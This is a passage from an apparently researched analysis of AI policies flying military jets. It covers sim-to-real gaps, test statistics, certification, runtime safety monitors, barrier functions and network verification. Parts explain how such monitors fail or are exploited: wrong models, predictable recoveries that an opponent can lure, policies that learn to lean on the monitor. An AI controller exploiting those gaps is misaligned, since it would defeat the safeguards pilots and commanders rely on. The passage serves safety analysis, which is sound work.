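In September 2023 the X-62A fought a real F-16 flown by a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes these flights as the first of their kind. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and finished with nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. That speed appears to be the closing speed, because Colonel James Valpiani, then head of the Test Pilot School, described the risk of dogfighting as 1,200 miles an hour "of closure". At that rate two aircraft close a 2,000-foot gap in 1.1 seconds. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the aircraft flew at Mach 2, which looks like a misunderstanding of the same figure.

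Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reported that officials withheld the win-loss record of the dogfights on national security grounds, although Valpiani said the policies "performed well in general". Shield AI's president told The War Zone that its fighter policy won 99.9 per cent of engagements, but this is a marketing claim because the company did not specify the opponents or conditions.

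Officials were more open about safety. The safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights, and a statement in DARPA's video about the tests, which The Debrief attributes to Valpiani, said there were "no violations of the training rules". Programs had routinely broken these rules in the AlphaDogfight simulations, so following them in the air was an improvement. But the same statement credited the X-62A's safety features with letting the team take more technical risk, and officials did not report how often the automatic limits took over from a policy. If this happened often, the clean record is due as much to the limits as to what the policies learned. A handful of flights also cannot support the conclusion in FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* that the AI flew "just as safely as a human pilot".

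Shield AI published some of the standards in *Autonomy for the World*. The crew had to stop a fight if an aircraft went below 10,000 feet or the two came within 1,000 feet of each other. Before a live flight, a policy was expected to kill its opponent in more than 90 per cent of the fights it started on the offensive, and to die in fewer than 10 per cent of those it started on the defensive. The company also measured how smoothly the policy moved the controls. These requirements were sensible, but they mostly tested combat performance. A policy could meet the kill and death requirements while coming dangerously close to its opponent, so the separation limit was still needed.

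### Secretary Kendall's flight

On 2 May 2024 Frank Kendall, the civilian head of the Air Force, sat in the front seat of the X-62A while a policy flew it. The flight lasted about an hour and reached more than 550 miles per hour and five times the force of gravity, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *An AI-powered fighter jet took the Air Force’s leader* (2024). The report describes a fight with a crewed F-16 in which the aircraft came within 1,000 feet of each other, the limit that Shield AI gives. The Air Force's account, *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*, by Hatch and Kozaitis, mentions only a "simulated threat", which may be the same F-16 playing an enemy. It adds that neither Kendall nor the safety pilot touched the controls.

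Afterwards Kendall said he had seen enough to trust the still-developing AI to decide whether to launch weapons in war. He also said that humans would always oversee the use of weapons. The flight is weak support for trusting the AI with that decision. It showed that a policy could manoeuvre against another aircraft for an hour, but a decision to launch also depends on whether the target is an enemy, who else is nearby and what the commander wants. Kendall had other reasons for wanting the technology. He said not having it was "a security risk", and the Air Force planned a fleet of more than 1,000 uncrewed aircraft, partly because crewed fighters had become expensive.

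### How a simulator and an aircraft come apart

In The War Zone's *Next Big Challenge For AI Dogfighting Is Keeping Track Of Enemies*, Valpiani said the team found "many deviations, many differences from the simulation environments", even though a data link gave the policy its opponent's position, which a real enemy would not share. Hefron said this data was noisier than in simulation. Officials have not published the differences in detail. The example below uses invented numbers to show how the usual causes of such differences affect a single moment of a fight.

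The policy needs its opponent's position as an input. Suppose the opponent is 2,000 feet away and crossing at 800 feet per second, and the policy receives its position a tenth of a second late. By then the opponent has moved 80 feet, or about 2.3 degrees as seen from the attacker. The gun zone in the AlphaDogfight Trials reached only about one degree from the nose, so a policy that aimed perfectly at the reported position would miss. Random sensor noise adds an error that changes with each reading, and a policy that reacts to every reading will jerk the controls about.

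The policy sends commands to actuators that move the control surfaces, the hinged parts of the wings and tail that turn the aircraft. These actuators have a top speed. If a surface can move 60 degrees per second and the policy sends a new command ten times a second, the surface moves at most 6 degrees between commands. In a simulator without that limit, a policy might learn to win by swinging the surface 20 degrees one way and then the other on successive commands, which the real aircraft could not do.

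The real aircraft may also respond differently from the simulated one, and small errors can build up. If the simulated aircraft turns at 15 degrees per second and the real one at 14, the real aircraft is 4 degrees behind after four seconds. The policy can correct for this by pulling harder, but the harder turn uses up speed that the simulated aircraft would have kept. The fight then moves into states that were rare in training, where the policy's next choice may be worse.

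Because a policy looks at the situation many times a second, it can correct a lot of these errors. Delay is more troublesome because the policy may be correcting an error that has already gone. Let eₜ be the aiming error at step t, and suppose a policy turns the aircraft by the full error it sees. Without delay, an error of 4 degrees disappears in one step. If the policy sees the error one step late, the rule becomes

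eₜ₊₁ = eₜ − eₜ₋₁

Suppose a policy turns the nose by the full error it sees, but sees that error one step late. If the error has been steady at 4 degrees for a step, the errors are then 4, 0, −4, −4, 0, 4, 4 and so on, and the nose swings from side to side forever. A gentler policy that turns by half the error it sees gives 4, 2, 0, −1, −1, −0.5, 0, and the swings die away. Without delay, the gentler policy takes longer to aim, with errors of 4, 2, 1 and 0.5. A search in a simulator that leaves out delay would therefore favour the policy that fails in the air.

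### Ways to narrow the gap

The standard remedy is to vary the simulator during training, which researchers call domain randomisation. Before each practice fight, the program draws a set of simulator parameters, ξ, such as the delay, the sensor noise, the aircraft's weight and the strength of its controls. Training then looks for the policy with the highest average score over all these versions of the aircraft:

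J(θ) = E over ξ of E[Σ γᵗrₜ | ξ]

If half the practice fights have no delay and half have a delay of one step, the policy that swings forever does very badly in half of them, and training is likely to produce the gentler one, which aims more slowly when there is no delay. A policy that does well on average can still fail under a rare combination of parameters, and the designers have to choose the ranges. First Lieutenant James Wang, a flight test engineer who worked on a later X-62A project, described the method to Aerospace America as a "hope" that the real aircraft would fall within the variations used in training. SAMUEL's designers had relied on much the same hope in 1990.

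Engineers can also correct the simulator with flight data. They compare the path the aircraft flew with the path the simulator predicted, adjust the model until the two agree, and retrain the policy. Teams used the X-62A's flight data this way, retraining its policies in the simulator rather than in flight. The corrected model is most reliable near the conditions the aircraft flew, and may still be wrong near the limits that test pilots avoided.

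Some differences come from the computer, so Shield AI tests each policy on real aircraft hardware before it flies. These tests can reveal processing delays, as well as the small differences between processors that turned some of Lockheed Martin's simulated wins into losses. Another option is to have the policy choose only a heading, altitude and speed, and let a conventional autopilot move the control surfaces. The autopilot can compensate for many of the aerodynamic errors, but the policy then depends on how the autopilot is set up, as Sun and Tan found when they put their policy in other simulated aircraft.

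In early test flights of the X-62A, pilots told Shield AI that its policy closed in too aggressively for gun shots. They suggested a rule of thumb that tied closing speed to distance, and the company says that adding it to the training immediately improved precision and safety. Shield AI attributes the problem to a mismatch between simulation and flight. The aggressive closing may have come as much from the score used in training, as Heron's last-moment head-on attacks probably did. If the score was the cause, varying the delay or the aerodynamics in simulation would have been the wrong remedy.

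### Missiles, jamming and a real sensor

Lockheed Martin worked with the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory, which flies L-29s, small jet trainers. Aerospace Manufacturing and Design described a test of jamming support for a simulated attack on ground targets. Human pilots flew two L-29s, following heading, altitude and speed cues from learned policies, but could ignore any cue that seemed unsafe. According to the companies' account, on the first day the policies kept the aircraft so well aligned that the enemy radar never tracked the fighter they were protecting. This tested the policies' plans on real aircraft, but the result also depended on the pilots' skill.

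In later intercept trials, a policy controlled an L-29 directly through the same kind of commands. Mobility Engineering's *Skunk Works Successfully Demonstrates AI in Air-To-Air Tactical Intercepts* reports that each flight included eight test cases, such as head-on fights and firing or evading missiles, all against a virtual opponent. The head of the Iowa laboratory said the system "performed even better in live flight than in simulation". This difference means that the simulation was wrong. An error that helps in one set of tests could hurt in another, so engineers need to explain it just as they would a bad result.

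Wang worked on Have Remy, a project in which Test Pilot School students flew Lockheed Martin's missile-evasion policies on the X-62A in autumn 2025. They selected a policy and a scenario on a tablet, then handed control to the policy, which responded to a simulated missile. The run ended when the aircraft escaped, the missile hit or the aircraft exceeded a safety limit. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports over 100 test points and "robust" transfer from simulation. Aerospace America reports about half a dozen flights and at least five policies, so each policy probably had at most a few dozen test points. Lockheed Martin did not report how many runs ended because of a safety limit.

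The policies mostly rolled and pulled, or weaved, as the pilots expected. Once, to go left, a policy banked right and pushed the nose down, which lifted the crew out of their seats. The students had watched the policies in a simulator cockpit beforehand but still had to ask what this one was doing. The manoeuvre may have been a good one, but because the missile was simulated, the flight could show that a real F-16 can fly the manoeuvre, not that it would defeat a real missile.

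A test in April 2026 directly addressed the largest simplification in the earlier tests by replacing some of the simulated information with data from a real sensor. In HAVE HEAT, learned policies on the X-62A used live readings from an infrared sensor to intercept a real T-38 trainer, according to Test Wing spokesman Kohler in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. Kohler told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*, that human operators had locked on to the targets in the 2024 dogfights, whereas this time the AI did so itself. Lockheed Martin counted 27 completed intercepts in eight flights, but the success rate can't be calculated without the number of attempts. An intercept is also easier than a dogfight with an evading opponent.

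The Air Force is also moving beyond its single X-62A. In July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced that a policy was flying an F-16 modified under the VENOM programme, which The War Zone says will convert six aircraft. A kit connects the policy to the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software, and a pilot on board can switch between human and AI control. Valpiani, by then a DARPA programme manager, said that "many hard questions remain" about how trustworthy combat AI would be in the confusion of modern war. A summary of Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* in September 2026 described mock dogfights within visual range as routine and combat beyond visual range as the next step.

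Outside the United States, Saab and the German company Helsing announced in June 2025 that Helsing's Centaur policy had flown a Gripen E fighter on three flights, the last against a real Gripen D. It manoeuvred beyond visual range and told the pilot when to fire. Both companies were promoting their own products, and they published no failure data. In China, researchers reported in 2023 that a small AI-controlled drone had beaten one flown by a person on the ground. The Associated Press wrote a year later that there was no sign of China testing combat AI outside a simulator. That might have been true of full-size fighters, but it overlooked the drones.

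Nearly all these aircraft carried a pilot, but the XQ-58A Valkyrie is an uncrewed jet. Policies from AFRL's long-range combat programme flew it over a range in Florida. The U.S. Air Force's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* says the flight proved a multi-layer safety framework, which had to do the job of a safety pilot.

### What 21 clean flights can show

Suppose every flight has the same chance p of a safety failure, and that one flight does not affect the next. The chance of n flights in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

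p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of the X-62A's 21 flights had a safety failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 13 per cent per flight. A policy that failed on one flight in eight, on average, would still have had a 6 per cent chance of completing all 21 without a failure.

| Clean flights | Upper bound on failures per flight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 21 | 13% |
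| 300 | 1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or one in 100,000 |

Adding the roughly two dozen dogfights that the Associated Press counted by May 2024 would lower the upper bound on the failure rate to about 6 per cent, if those were also free of failures. To show that failures happen on fewer than one flight in 100,000, a team would need about 300,000 flights without a failure. The X-62A made its 21 flights in about ten months, and at that rate 300,000 flights would take around 12,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 100 times a year, could make them in three years, but the air force would have fielded the aircraft before it had the evidence.

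The formula also assumes that every flight tested the same policy, but the X-62A flew policies from several developers, and The War Zone reported that engineers reprogrammed them almost daily. If the 21 flights had tested seven versions three times each, the bound for any one version would be 63 per cent. A version first installed after the last flight would have had no flight tests.

Discarding all the earlier evidence after every change would be too strict, because much of the software stays the same and engineers usually change it to fix a problem they have seen. But the fix may create a new problem elsewhere, and retraining can alter a network's response to situations unrelated to the fix. Anyone who wants to count the earlier flights therefore has to show, through more simulator tests, that the new version behaves like the old one.

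The 13 per cent bound also covers only the policy together with its safety pilot and automatic limits, in tests that began gently and stayed within agreed rules. It does not apply to flights without the pilot or against an enemy who does not follow the rules. In 2024 Valpiani said that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify machine learning for flight-critical systems.

Counting accidents makes poor use of these expensive flights. Each flight shows only once whether anything went wrong, but it provides thousands of measurements of how far the aircraft departed from the simulator's prediction. If a team published those errors by speed, altitude and angle of attack, others could judge where the simulator can be trusted and where nobody has checked it. Engineers could then run millions of simulated fights with errors of that size added to the simulator. The rarest and most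 violent manoeuvres would remain the hardest to check, because test pilots have good reasons to avoid them.

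## Proofs and safety monitors for learned policies

A proof can cover manoeuvres that no test pilot would fly, as long as its assumptions hold. For a learned policy, engineers can try to prove something about the network itself, or prove that a simpler system will intervene before the network breaks a limit. The second approach has progressed much further in real aircraft. Both are needed because engineers learn very little about a network from the usual process for approving aircraft software.

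### Why tracing code to requirements fails

Ordinary approval of airborne software starts from written requirements. Suppose a requirement forbids extending the flaps above 250 knots. A programmer writes code that blocks the command above that speed, a reviewer traces the code back to the requirement, and testers try speeds on both sides of the limit. The testers also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests ran, because an untested line might do something the requirements don't call for. DO-178C, the main civil standard for airborne software, follows this pattern.

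Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain why each step fails for a neural network. Nobody writes requirements for most of its behaviour, because that behaviour comes from training. Its weights have no meaning that a reviewer could match to a requirement. Coverage is also uninformative, because every input passes through all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100 per cent. A combat policy tested once in straight and level flight would get the same coverage score as one tested in a thousand head-on passes.

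A reviewer can still check the short, conventional code that does the network's arithmetic. But if the weights are bad, the aircraft will fly badly even when the arithmetic is correct, and the standard has no step for judging the weights.

### Where the standards stand

Civil authorities grade software by the worst consequence of its failure, from level A, where failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would not affect safety. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard for machine learning since 2019. According to the committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use, and only in software no more critical than level C. Reinforcement learning is deferred to the second issue. The first issue will therefore not cover a policy that learned to fly a fighter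 by trial and error, both because of how it learned and because of how serious its failure could be.

The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee was aiming at the time to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, due on 31 December. It also listed a study of what reinforcement learning would require, due in June 2027.

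The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance for machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them, but not yet for more autonomous systems. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first exclude levels A and B and accept only supervised learning done before deployment. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual applications. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show that a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes meets the rules. The network is at level D, and the pilot can ignore its recommendations. It is a sensible first case, but very different from a network that moves the controls in a dogfight.

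The US services judge the airworthiness of combat aircraft against criteria in a Defense Department handbook, MIL-HDBK-516C, which they tailor to each aircraft. That edition dates from 2014, years before learned policies flew fighters. Valpiani's 2024 remark that nobody could yet certify flight-critical machine learning also applied to the military.

ASTM F3269, a standard practice revised in 2021, describes how to put a function too complex to verify inside a system that monitors it and can switch to a backup. The hard evidence then has to come from the monitor and the backup. It is still unsettled how much this relaxes the demands on the network. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that EASA is exploring runtime monitors as evidence, but that it will not lower a network's assurance level merely because the network is part of a larger system.

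### A monitor, a backup and a switch

Runtime assurance has four parts. The learned policy, which nobody trusts, proposes a command. A backup controller, which engineers do trust, can perform some simple recovery such as levelling the wings and climbing. A monitor predicts what the proposed command would lead to, and a switching rule decides which command reaches the aircraft:

u = u_policy if the backup could still keep the aircraft safe afterwards

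u = u_backup otherwise

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) used a rule of this kind to keep a simulated pendulum upright in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance…*. The monitor first simulated one step of the policy's command. If that step left the pendulum outside its limits, the backup took over. Otherwise, the monitor simulated up to 100 more steps with the backup in control, and it allowed the policy's command only if the backup could keep the pendulum within its limits.

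The monitor checks only that an escape will still be possible after the next step, which is far easier than judging whether the policy's plan is good. The backup may also be simple enough for reviewers to trace it to requirements in the usual way.

The safe set contains only the states from which some sequence of commands can keep the aircraft within its limits indefinitely. A jet in a steep dive 50 feet above the ground may still be within its limits, but it is outside the safe set because no command can prevent a crash.

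An enemy who could predict when a safety monitor would pull a jet up could also exploit the recovery. A learned policy won this way with the "Dive and Chase" tactic, drawing its opponent down until the opponent's altitude protection made it climb.

### Changing a command as little as possible

A switch hands over all control at once. A control barrier function allows a gentler intervention. Let x be the aircraft's state, including its altitude and speed, and let u be the command. The aircraft's motion is

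ẋ = f(x) + G(x)u

where f(x) is how the state would change without the command and G(x) is the effect the command has. The designers choose a function h(x) that measures the safety margin, so that the safe set is every state with h(x) ≥ 0. A command passes if

∇h(x) · [f(x) + G(x)u] ≥ −αh(x)

Here ∇h(x) describes how the margin changes with each part of the state, so the left side is the rate at which the margin grows or shrinks under the command u. The positive number α sets how fast the margin may shrink. Far from the limit, the right side is a large negative number, so almost any command satisfies the condition. At the limit, h is zero and the margin must not shrink. An aircraft that starts in the safe set and always satisfies the condition never leaves it.

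If the policy's command fails the test, the filter sends the nearest command that passes. It chooses the u that minimizes ‖u − u_policy‖² while satisfying the condition and staying within what the aircraft can do. If the policy's command passes, the filter leaves it unchanged.

Take a jet at height H above the ground, sinking at v = 600 feet per second, that can produce a net upward acceleration of a = 5 g, or 161 feet per second squared. It needs

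v² / 2a = 600² / (2 × 161) ≈ 1,120 feet

to level out. Its margin is the height left over, h = H − v²/2a. If the policy commands a net upward acceleration u, the margin changes at a rate of v(u/a − 1), and the barrier condition becomes

u ≥ a(1 − αh/v)

Suppose α is 0.25 per second and the policy asks for only 1 g.

| Height | Margin h | Least upward acceleration allowed | Command sent |
|---|---|---|---|
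| 3,520 ft | 2,400 ft | 0 g | 1 g, unchanged |
| 2,320 ft | 1,200 ft | 2.5 g | 2.5 g |
| 1,120 ft | 0 ft | 5 g | 5 g |

A switching monitor would not have intervened until the last row, when it would have commanded the full pull. The filter intervenes earlier but less sharply. In practice, both have to act above 1,120 feet, because the calculation assumes that the wings are level and the acceleration is immediate. If the jet is banked and takes a second to roll upright, it loses another 600 feet.

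### When the monitor has the wrong aircraft in its model

If the same jet can produce only 4 g, it needs about 1,400 feet to pull out of the dive. A monitor set for 5 g still does not intervene until 1,120 feet, and the jet hits the ground sinking at about 270 feet per second. The proof is correct, but it assumes an aircraft that can pull 5 g.

Heavy weapons, low speed, battle damage or a programming error could cause such a shortfall. In level flight a jet already produces 1 g of lift to hold itself up, so a pull that reads 5 g in the cockpit gives only about 4 g of net upward acceleration.

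One remedy is to set the monitor for the aircraft least able to pull up. With a setting of 4 g, a healthy jet would pull up about 280 feet higher than it had to. The extra height matters little over a training range, but in a low-level fight it could expose the jet to enemy radar or spoil an attack, and the people running the fight would be tempted to turn the monitor off.

### Safety limits on the X-62A

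The X-62A's safety monitor dates from the late 1990s and, according to The Air Current, tracks more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, said that after a trip things still look bad at first, "but then they slowly get better".

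The school did not change this system when it installed learned policies. Gray called the policies "completely unproven robots", yet the school rated all their test flights as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal flying in an F-16. The trips partly explain how the team could fly new versions of its software within hours of changing them, which would have been impractical if each version had needed separate approval. An uncrewed jet would need additional safeguards, because the trips rely on a pilot to fly the aircraft afterwards.

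In September 2024 a team tried a more gradual system on the same aircraft. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe what they believe was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. Their system, Guardrails, repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees, and computes the margin h that would be left during it. It then mixes two commands:

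u = (1 − λ)u_pilot + λu_backup, with λ = e^(−βh) while h is positive

The positive number β sets how sharply control shifts. Far from a limit, λ is almost zero and the pilot's command goes through nearly unchanged. At the limit, λ is one and only the backup's command remains. When λ is 0.25, a pilot's command to roll right at 80 degrees per second and a backup command to roll left at 20 combine into a command to roll right at 55. This mixture is not always the smallest possible change, but it avoids the heavy computation needed to find that change for such a complicated aircraft.

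In one test, the pilot deliberately tried to climb above 22,700 feet and then descend below 18,700 feet, but Guardrails kept the jet within those limits. In others, the pilot tried to bank towards forbidden airspace and Guardrails turned the jet away. Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points in five flights.

The g limit was less exact. The pilot pulled hard against a limit of 4 g, and the measured load exceeded it by fractions of a g. Guardrails had capped the command, which would have worked if the aircraft's response had risen smoothly to the commanded value without overshooting, but the real response was more complicated. Such an overshoot is harmless in an F-16 at 4 g, but it is the same kind of error as in the pull-up example, and a limit set at the ground leaves no room for it. Guardrails also treated the jet as a single point flying exactly where its nose pointed,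 and ignored wind. Near the altitude limits, the jet bounced up and down as control passed back and forth.

A human pilot flew all these tests, although the system can also supervise a learned policy. A pilot trying to break the limits tests the system hard, but a policy can repeat an awkward command many times a second and may have learned habits that no pilot has. The tests did not include avoiding other aircraft, which is the most important limit in a dogfight. Singletary and colleagues leave that to future work.

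In April 2026 the school tested "enhanced safety rules" on the X-62A, meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits the user sets, alongside an outside company's policy. Kohler gives no results for the rules. According to The Aviationist (2026), the Have Remy missile-evasion project tested a different kind of monitor, which measured how closely a policy's behaviour in the air matched its behaviour in simulation. Such a monitor cannot save an aircraft by itself, but it could warn that the model behind the other monitors is no longer accurate.

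### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The best evidence that monitors work in everyday service comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which protects human pilots. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, reports that flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. Some of these pilots passed out in a hard turn, and others lost track of which way was up or concentrated too long on a target.

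Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes a system that predicts collisions with the ground from the aircraft's position, its performance and a stored terrain map. At the last moment the system rolls the wings level and pulls 5 g, though the pilot can override it. The company credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in late 2014. In one case, a student pilot with the Arizona Air National Guard lost consciousness during a high-speed manoeuvre. The system began the recovery, and the student then woke up and pulled harder.

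NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli branch gave the same totals as minimums in December 2026, while announcing that Israel would fit the system to its F-16s. Aviation Week reports that the US Navy is also about to start fitting it to its Super Hornet and Growler jets.

A save of this kind is convincing because an unconscious pilot in a dive would clearly have crashed without the system. The count of 12 saves does not include crashes that the system failed to prevent, or needless pull-ups. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system can prevent 98 per cent of fatal F-16 crashes of this type. That figure is a claim about capability and cannot be derived from the 12 saves.

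Even if that figure is right, it does not carry over directly to a learned policy. The chance of a crash is the chance that the pilot or policy needs rescuing, multiplied by the chance that the rescue fails. If the rescue fails one time in 50, a pilot who needs it once in 100,000 flights will crash once in 5 million flights, while a policy that needs it once in ten flights will crash once in 500.

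The multiplication also gives the wrong result if one cause can defeat both the policy and the monitor. AFRL notes that Auto GCAS depends on GPS and a digital terrain database. Jamming that gave a policy a false position could give the monitor the same one. Terrain data also does not include other aircraft, so Lockheed Martin and the US government developed a separate system to prevent midair collisions.

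Engineers have begun to use learning for the recovery maneuver. *An Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes from a project for the Hurjet, a Turkish jet trainer. A learned recovery might lose less altitude than a fixed roll and pull. But it would make the backup a neural network, and the argument for runtime assurance depends on a backup that people can check.

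### Training with the monitor on

A policy trained with a safety monitor may come to depend on it. If the monitor prevents every crash in training, crashes never lower the policy's score, and the policy may learn to fly at the limit and rely on the monitor to prevent crashes. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 policies to find out how often this happens. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft, in two and three dimensions. They repeated each set-up with ten random seeds, which fix the chance events in training, and then tested the finished policies with the monitor on and off.

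The docking results are for one learning algorithm and a monitor that switched to a backup. In half the set-ups, each switch slightly lowered the policy's score.

| Docking task | Penalty for intervention | Success, monitor on | Success, monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

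The pendulum policies succeeded every time with or without the monitor. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that policies "sometimes" become dependent on the monitor, and that whether one does can depend on the random seed. A penalty made dependence less likely but did not prevent it. Across all the experiments, the most reliable method was to train without a monitor and subtract points for breaking a limit. That method suits air combat well, since crashes in a simulator are harmless.

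Other experiments favour leaving the monitor on. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) warn that adding a filter only after training can degrade a policy's performance. They found that training with the filter improved performance, both in simulation and on a real small drone. In *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025), simulated air taxis consistently did better when their policies had trained with a filter than without one. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), removing both the monitor and its penalty raised one measure of a simulated quadrotor's deviation from 2.33 to 6.99.

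Much of this disagreement arises because the experiments measured different things. A policy trained with a filter can perform better than one trained without it when the filter is on, and worse when it is off. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training under a filter need not reduce performance, but the proof assumes that the filter stays on. An air force that trains a policy this way can no longer count the policy's own caution as a second layer of protection.

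All these comparisons warrant some scepticism. When Hamilton and colleagues tried to reproduce earlier work on safe learning, they found that some studies had given the safe method easier starting positions or tuned only its settings. Almost all the improvements vanished when they made the comparisons fair. The tasks were also much simpler than air combat. A team could easily run the same test on a combat policy by flying each simulated engagement twice, with the monitor on and then off, and publishing the crashes in both sets along with the number of interventions. Without the intervention count, readers could not tell that a policy winning 90 per cent of its fights had two interventions per fight, while one winning 85 per cent had none.

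Designers can also remove dangerous actions before the policy chooses. In *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight*, Rastgoftar (2026) does this for a simulated hypersonic vehicle by working out which throttle and angle-of-attack settings are admissible and letting the policy choose only among those. The method divides the vehicle's possible states into a finite number of groups, which is practical for a simple model but quickly becomes unmanageable as variables are added.

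Safety limits can also conflict. A jet with the ground close below and another aircraft close above may be able to keep a safe distance from either one but not both. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints* therefore counted how often simulated aircraft entered situations where their separation limits might conflict. Such situations would be common in a fight with ten or twenty aircraft.

### What a proof about a network can cover

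Verifying the network itself means proving that every input in some range leads to an acceptable output. Consider a tiny network with one input x between 0 and 1 and two hidden units:

z₁ = max(0, 2x − 1), z₂ = max(0, 1 − 2x), y = z₁ + z₂

Suppose the output y must never exceed 1.5. A verifier first bounds each unit separately and finds that each lies between 0 and 1. This shows only that y is at most 2, so the verifier splits the problem at x = 0.5. Below that point z₁ is always zero, and above it z₂ is always zero, so y is at most 1 in both halves. This proves the property for infinitely many inputs, which testing cannot do.

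A network with 300 hidden units is hard to verify because each unit can be on or off, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 10⁹⁰. Good verifiers rule out most of these without examining them one by one. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford checked networks of that size, with five inputs each, for a version of the ACAS X collision-warning system designed for uncrewed aircraft. They proved, for example, that certain networks would never report "clear of conflict" when an intruder was straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. They also found an input that made one network break another rule.

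Each policy in Lockheed Martin's AlphaDogfight program had more than 12,000 units in its hidden layer, 40 times as many. Newer verifiers can handle image-recognition networks with millions of weights, but mostly for narrow questions, such as whether a very slight alteration to one picture could change its label. An equivalent result for a combat policy might be that, in one particular situation, an error of a few feet in the opponent's position could not make the aircraft turn the other way.

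A learned policy makes thousands of decisions in a fight, and each one changes its next input. Suppose a verifier starts with the aircraft's position known to within 10 feet, and this uncertainty grows by 5 per cent at each decision. After 100 decisions, which take ten seconds at ten decisions per second, the uncertainty is about 1,300 feet, and the verifier can no longer rule out a collision even if none would happen.

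Reachability analysis instead computes the states from which an aircraft can avoid a collision whatever its opponent does. On a grid with 100 values for each variable, three variables give a million states and 13 give 10²⁶. *ConDR* (2026) trains networks to approximate the safe states for systems with three to 13 variables, then uses the networks as safety filters. Exact answers to check against existed only for the systems with three and six variables. In those two systems, aircraft that started from verified safe states and flew straight collided with a pursuer in 14 to 22 per cent of runs. *ConDR*'s filters had the lowest collision rates of the methods compared, and sometimes had no collisions. This is useful progress on problems with an active opponent, but a low collision rate in 400 runs is test evidence, with the same weakness as any other simulated record. Even the simplified model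 of a single X-62A in Guardrails has eight variables, more than either system with exact answers.

### Limits that nobody can write as a formula

All the limits above apply to quantities that an aircraft can measure or calculate, such as height, load and distance from a boundary. Preventing unlawful attacks in the same way would require a function h(x) that is positive for every lawful target and negative for every unlawful one, using only what the aircraft's sensors report. Nobody has such a function. Whether a target is lawful can depend on who is aboard, what they are doing, and how the harm to civilians would compare with the military gain. It is no easier to write a formula for whether a shot is wise or a tactic escalatory, since locking a radar onto a foreign fighter is routine during a war but may provoke one in peacetime.

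Commanders arguably already control much of what their forces do with simple limits, which a monitor can enforce. The monitor can block weapons use outside a set area or time, cap the number of shots, or keep every missile locked until a person releases it. A commander can also avoid many of the hard questions by choosing an area with no civilian traffic.

Such limits must be drawn carefully. If a missile can fly 100 kilometres and must not come down outside a square 300 kilometres across, the jet may fire only from a central square 100 kilometres across, which is a ninth of the area. If an airliner strays into the larger square, the monitor will treat it like anything else inside.

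Engineers could add a rule that the identification software must rate a target as hostile before the jet may fire. That rule is easy to enforce, but it checks only the software's rating, which may be wrong. Suppose the software correctly labels every enemy aircraft but wrongly labels 1 per cent of civilian aircraft as hostile. With two enemy and 200 civilian aircraft in range, it would on average label four aircraft as hostile, two of them civilian.

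Proofs that a person must consent to each shot have a similar gap. Engineers can prove that no missile will leave the aircraft without a signal from the operator's console, but not that the operator had the time and information to refuse.

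## Studies of pilots and expert judges

A rule that a person must approve each shot helps only if that person can recognise a bad shot in time to refuse it. This depends on whether experts can tell sound learned behaviour from unsound and whether pilots can supervise aircraft that do things nobody specified, and experiments with people can test both. The test pilots who approved of the X-31's manoeuvres and the colonel who lost to ALPHA gave informal opinions, but later researchers used rating forms, blind comparisons and sensors in the cockpit.

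### Rating machine-made opponents

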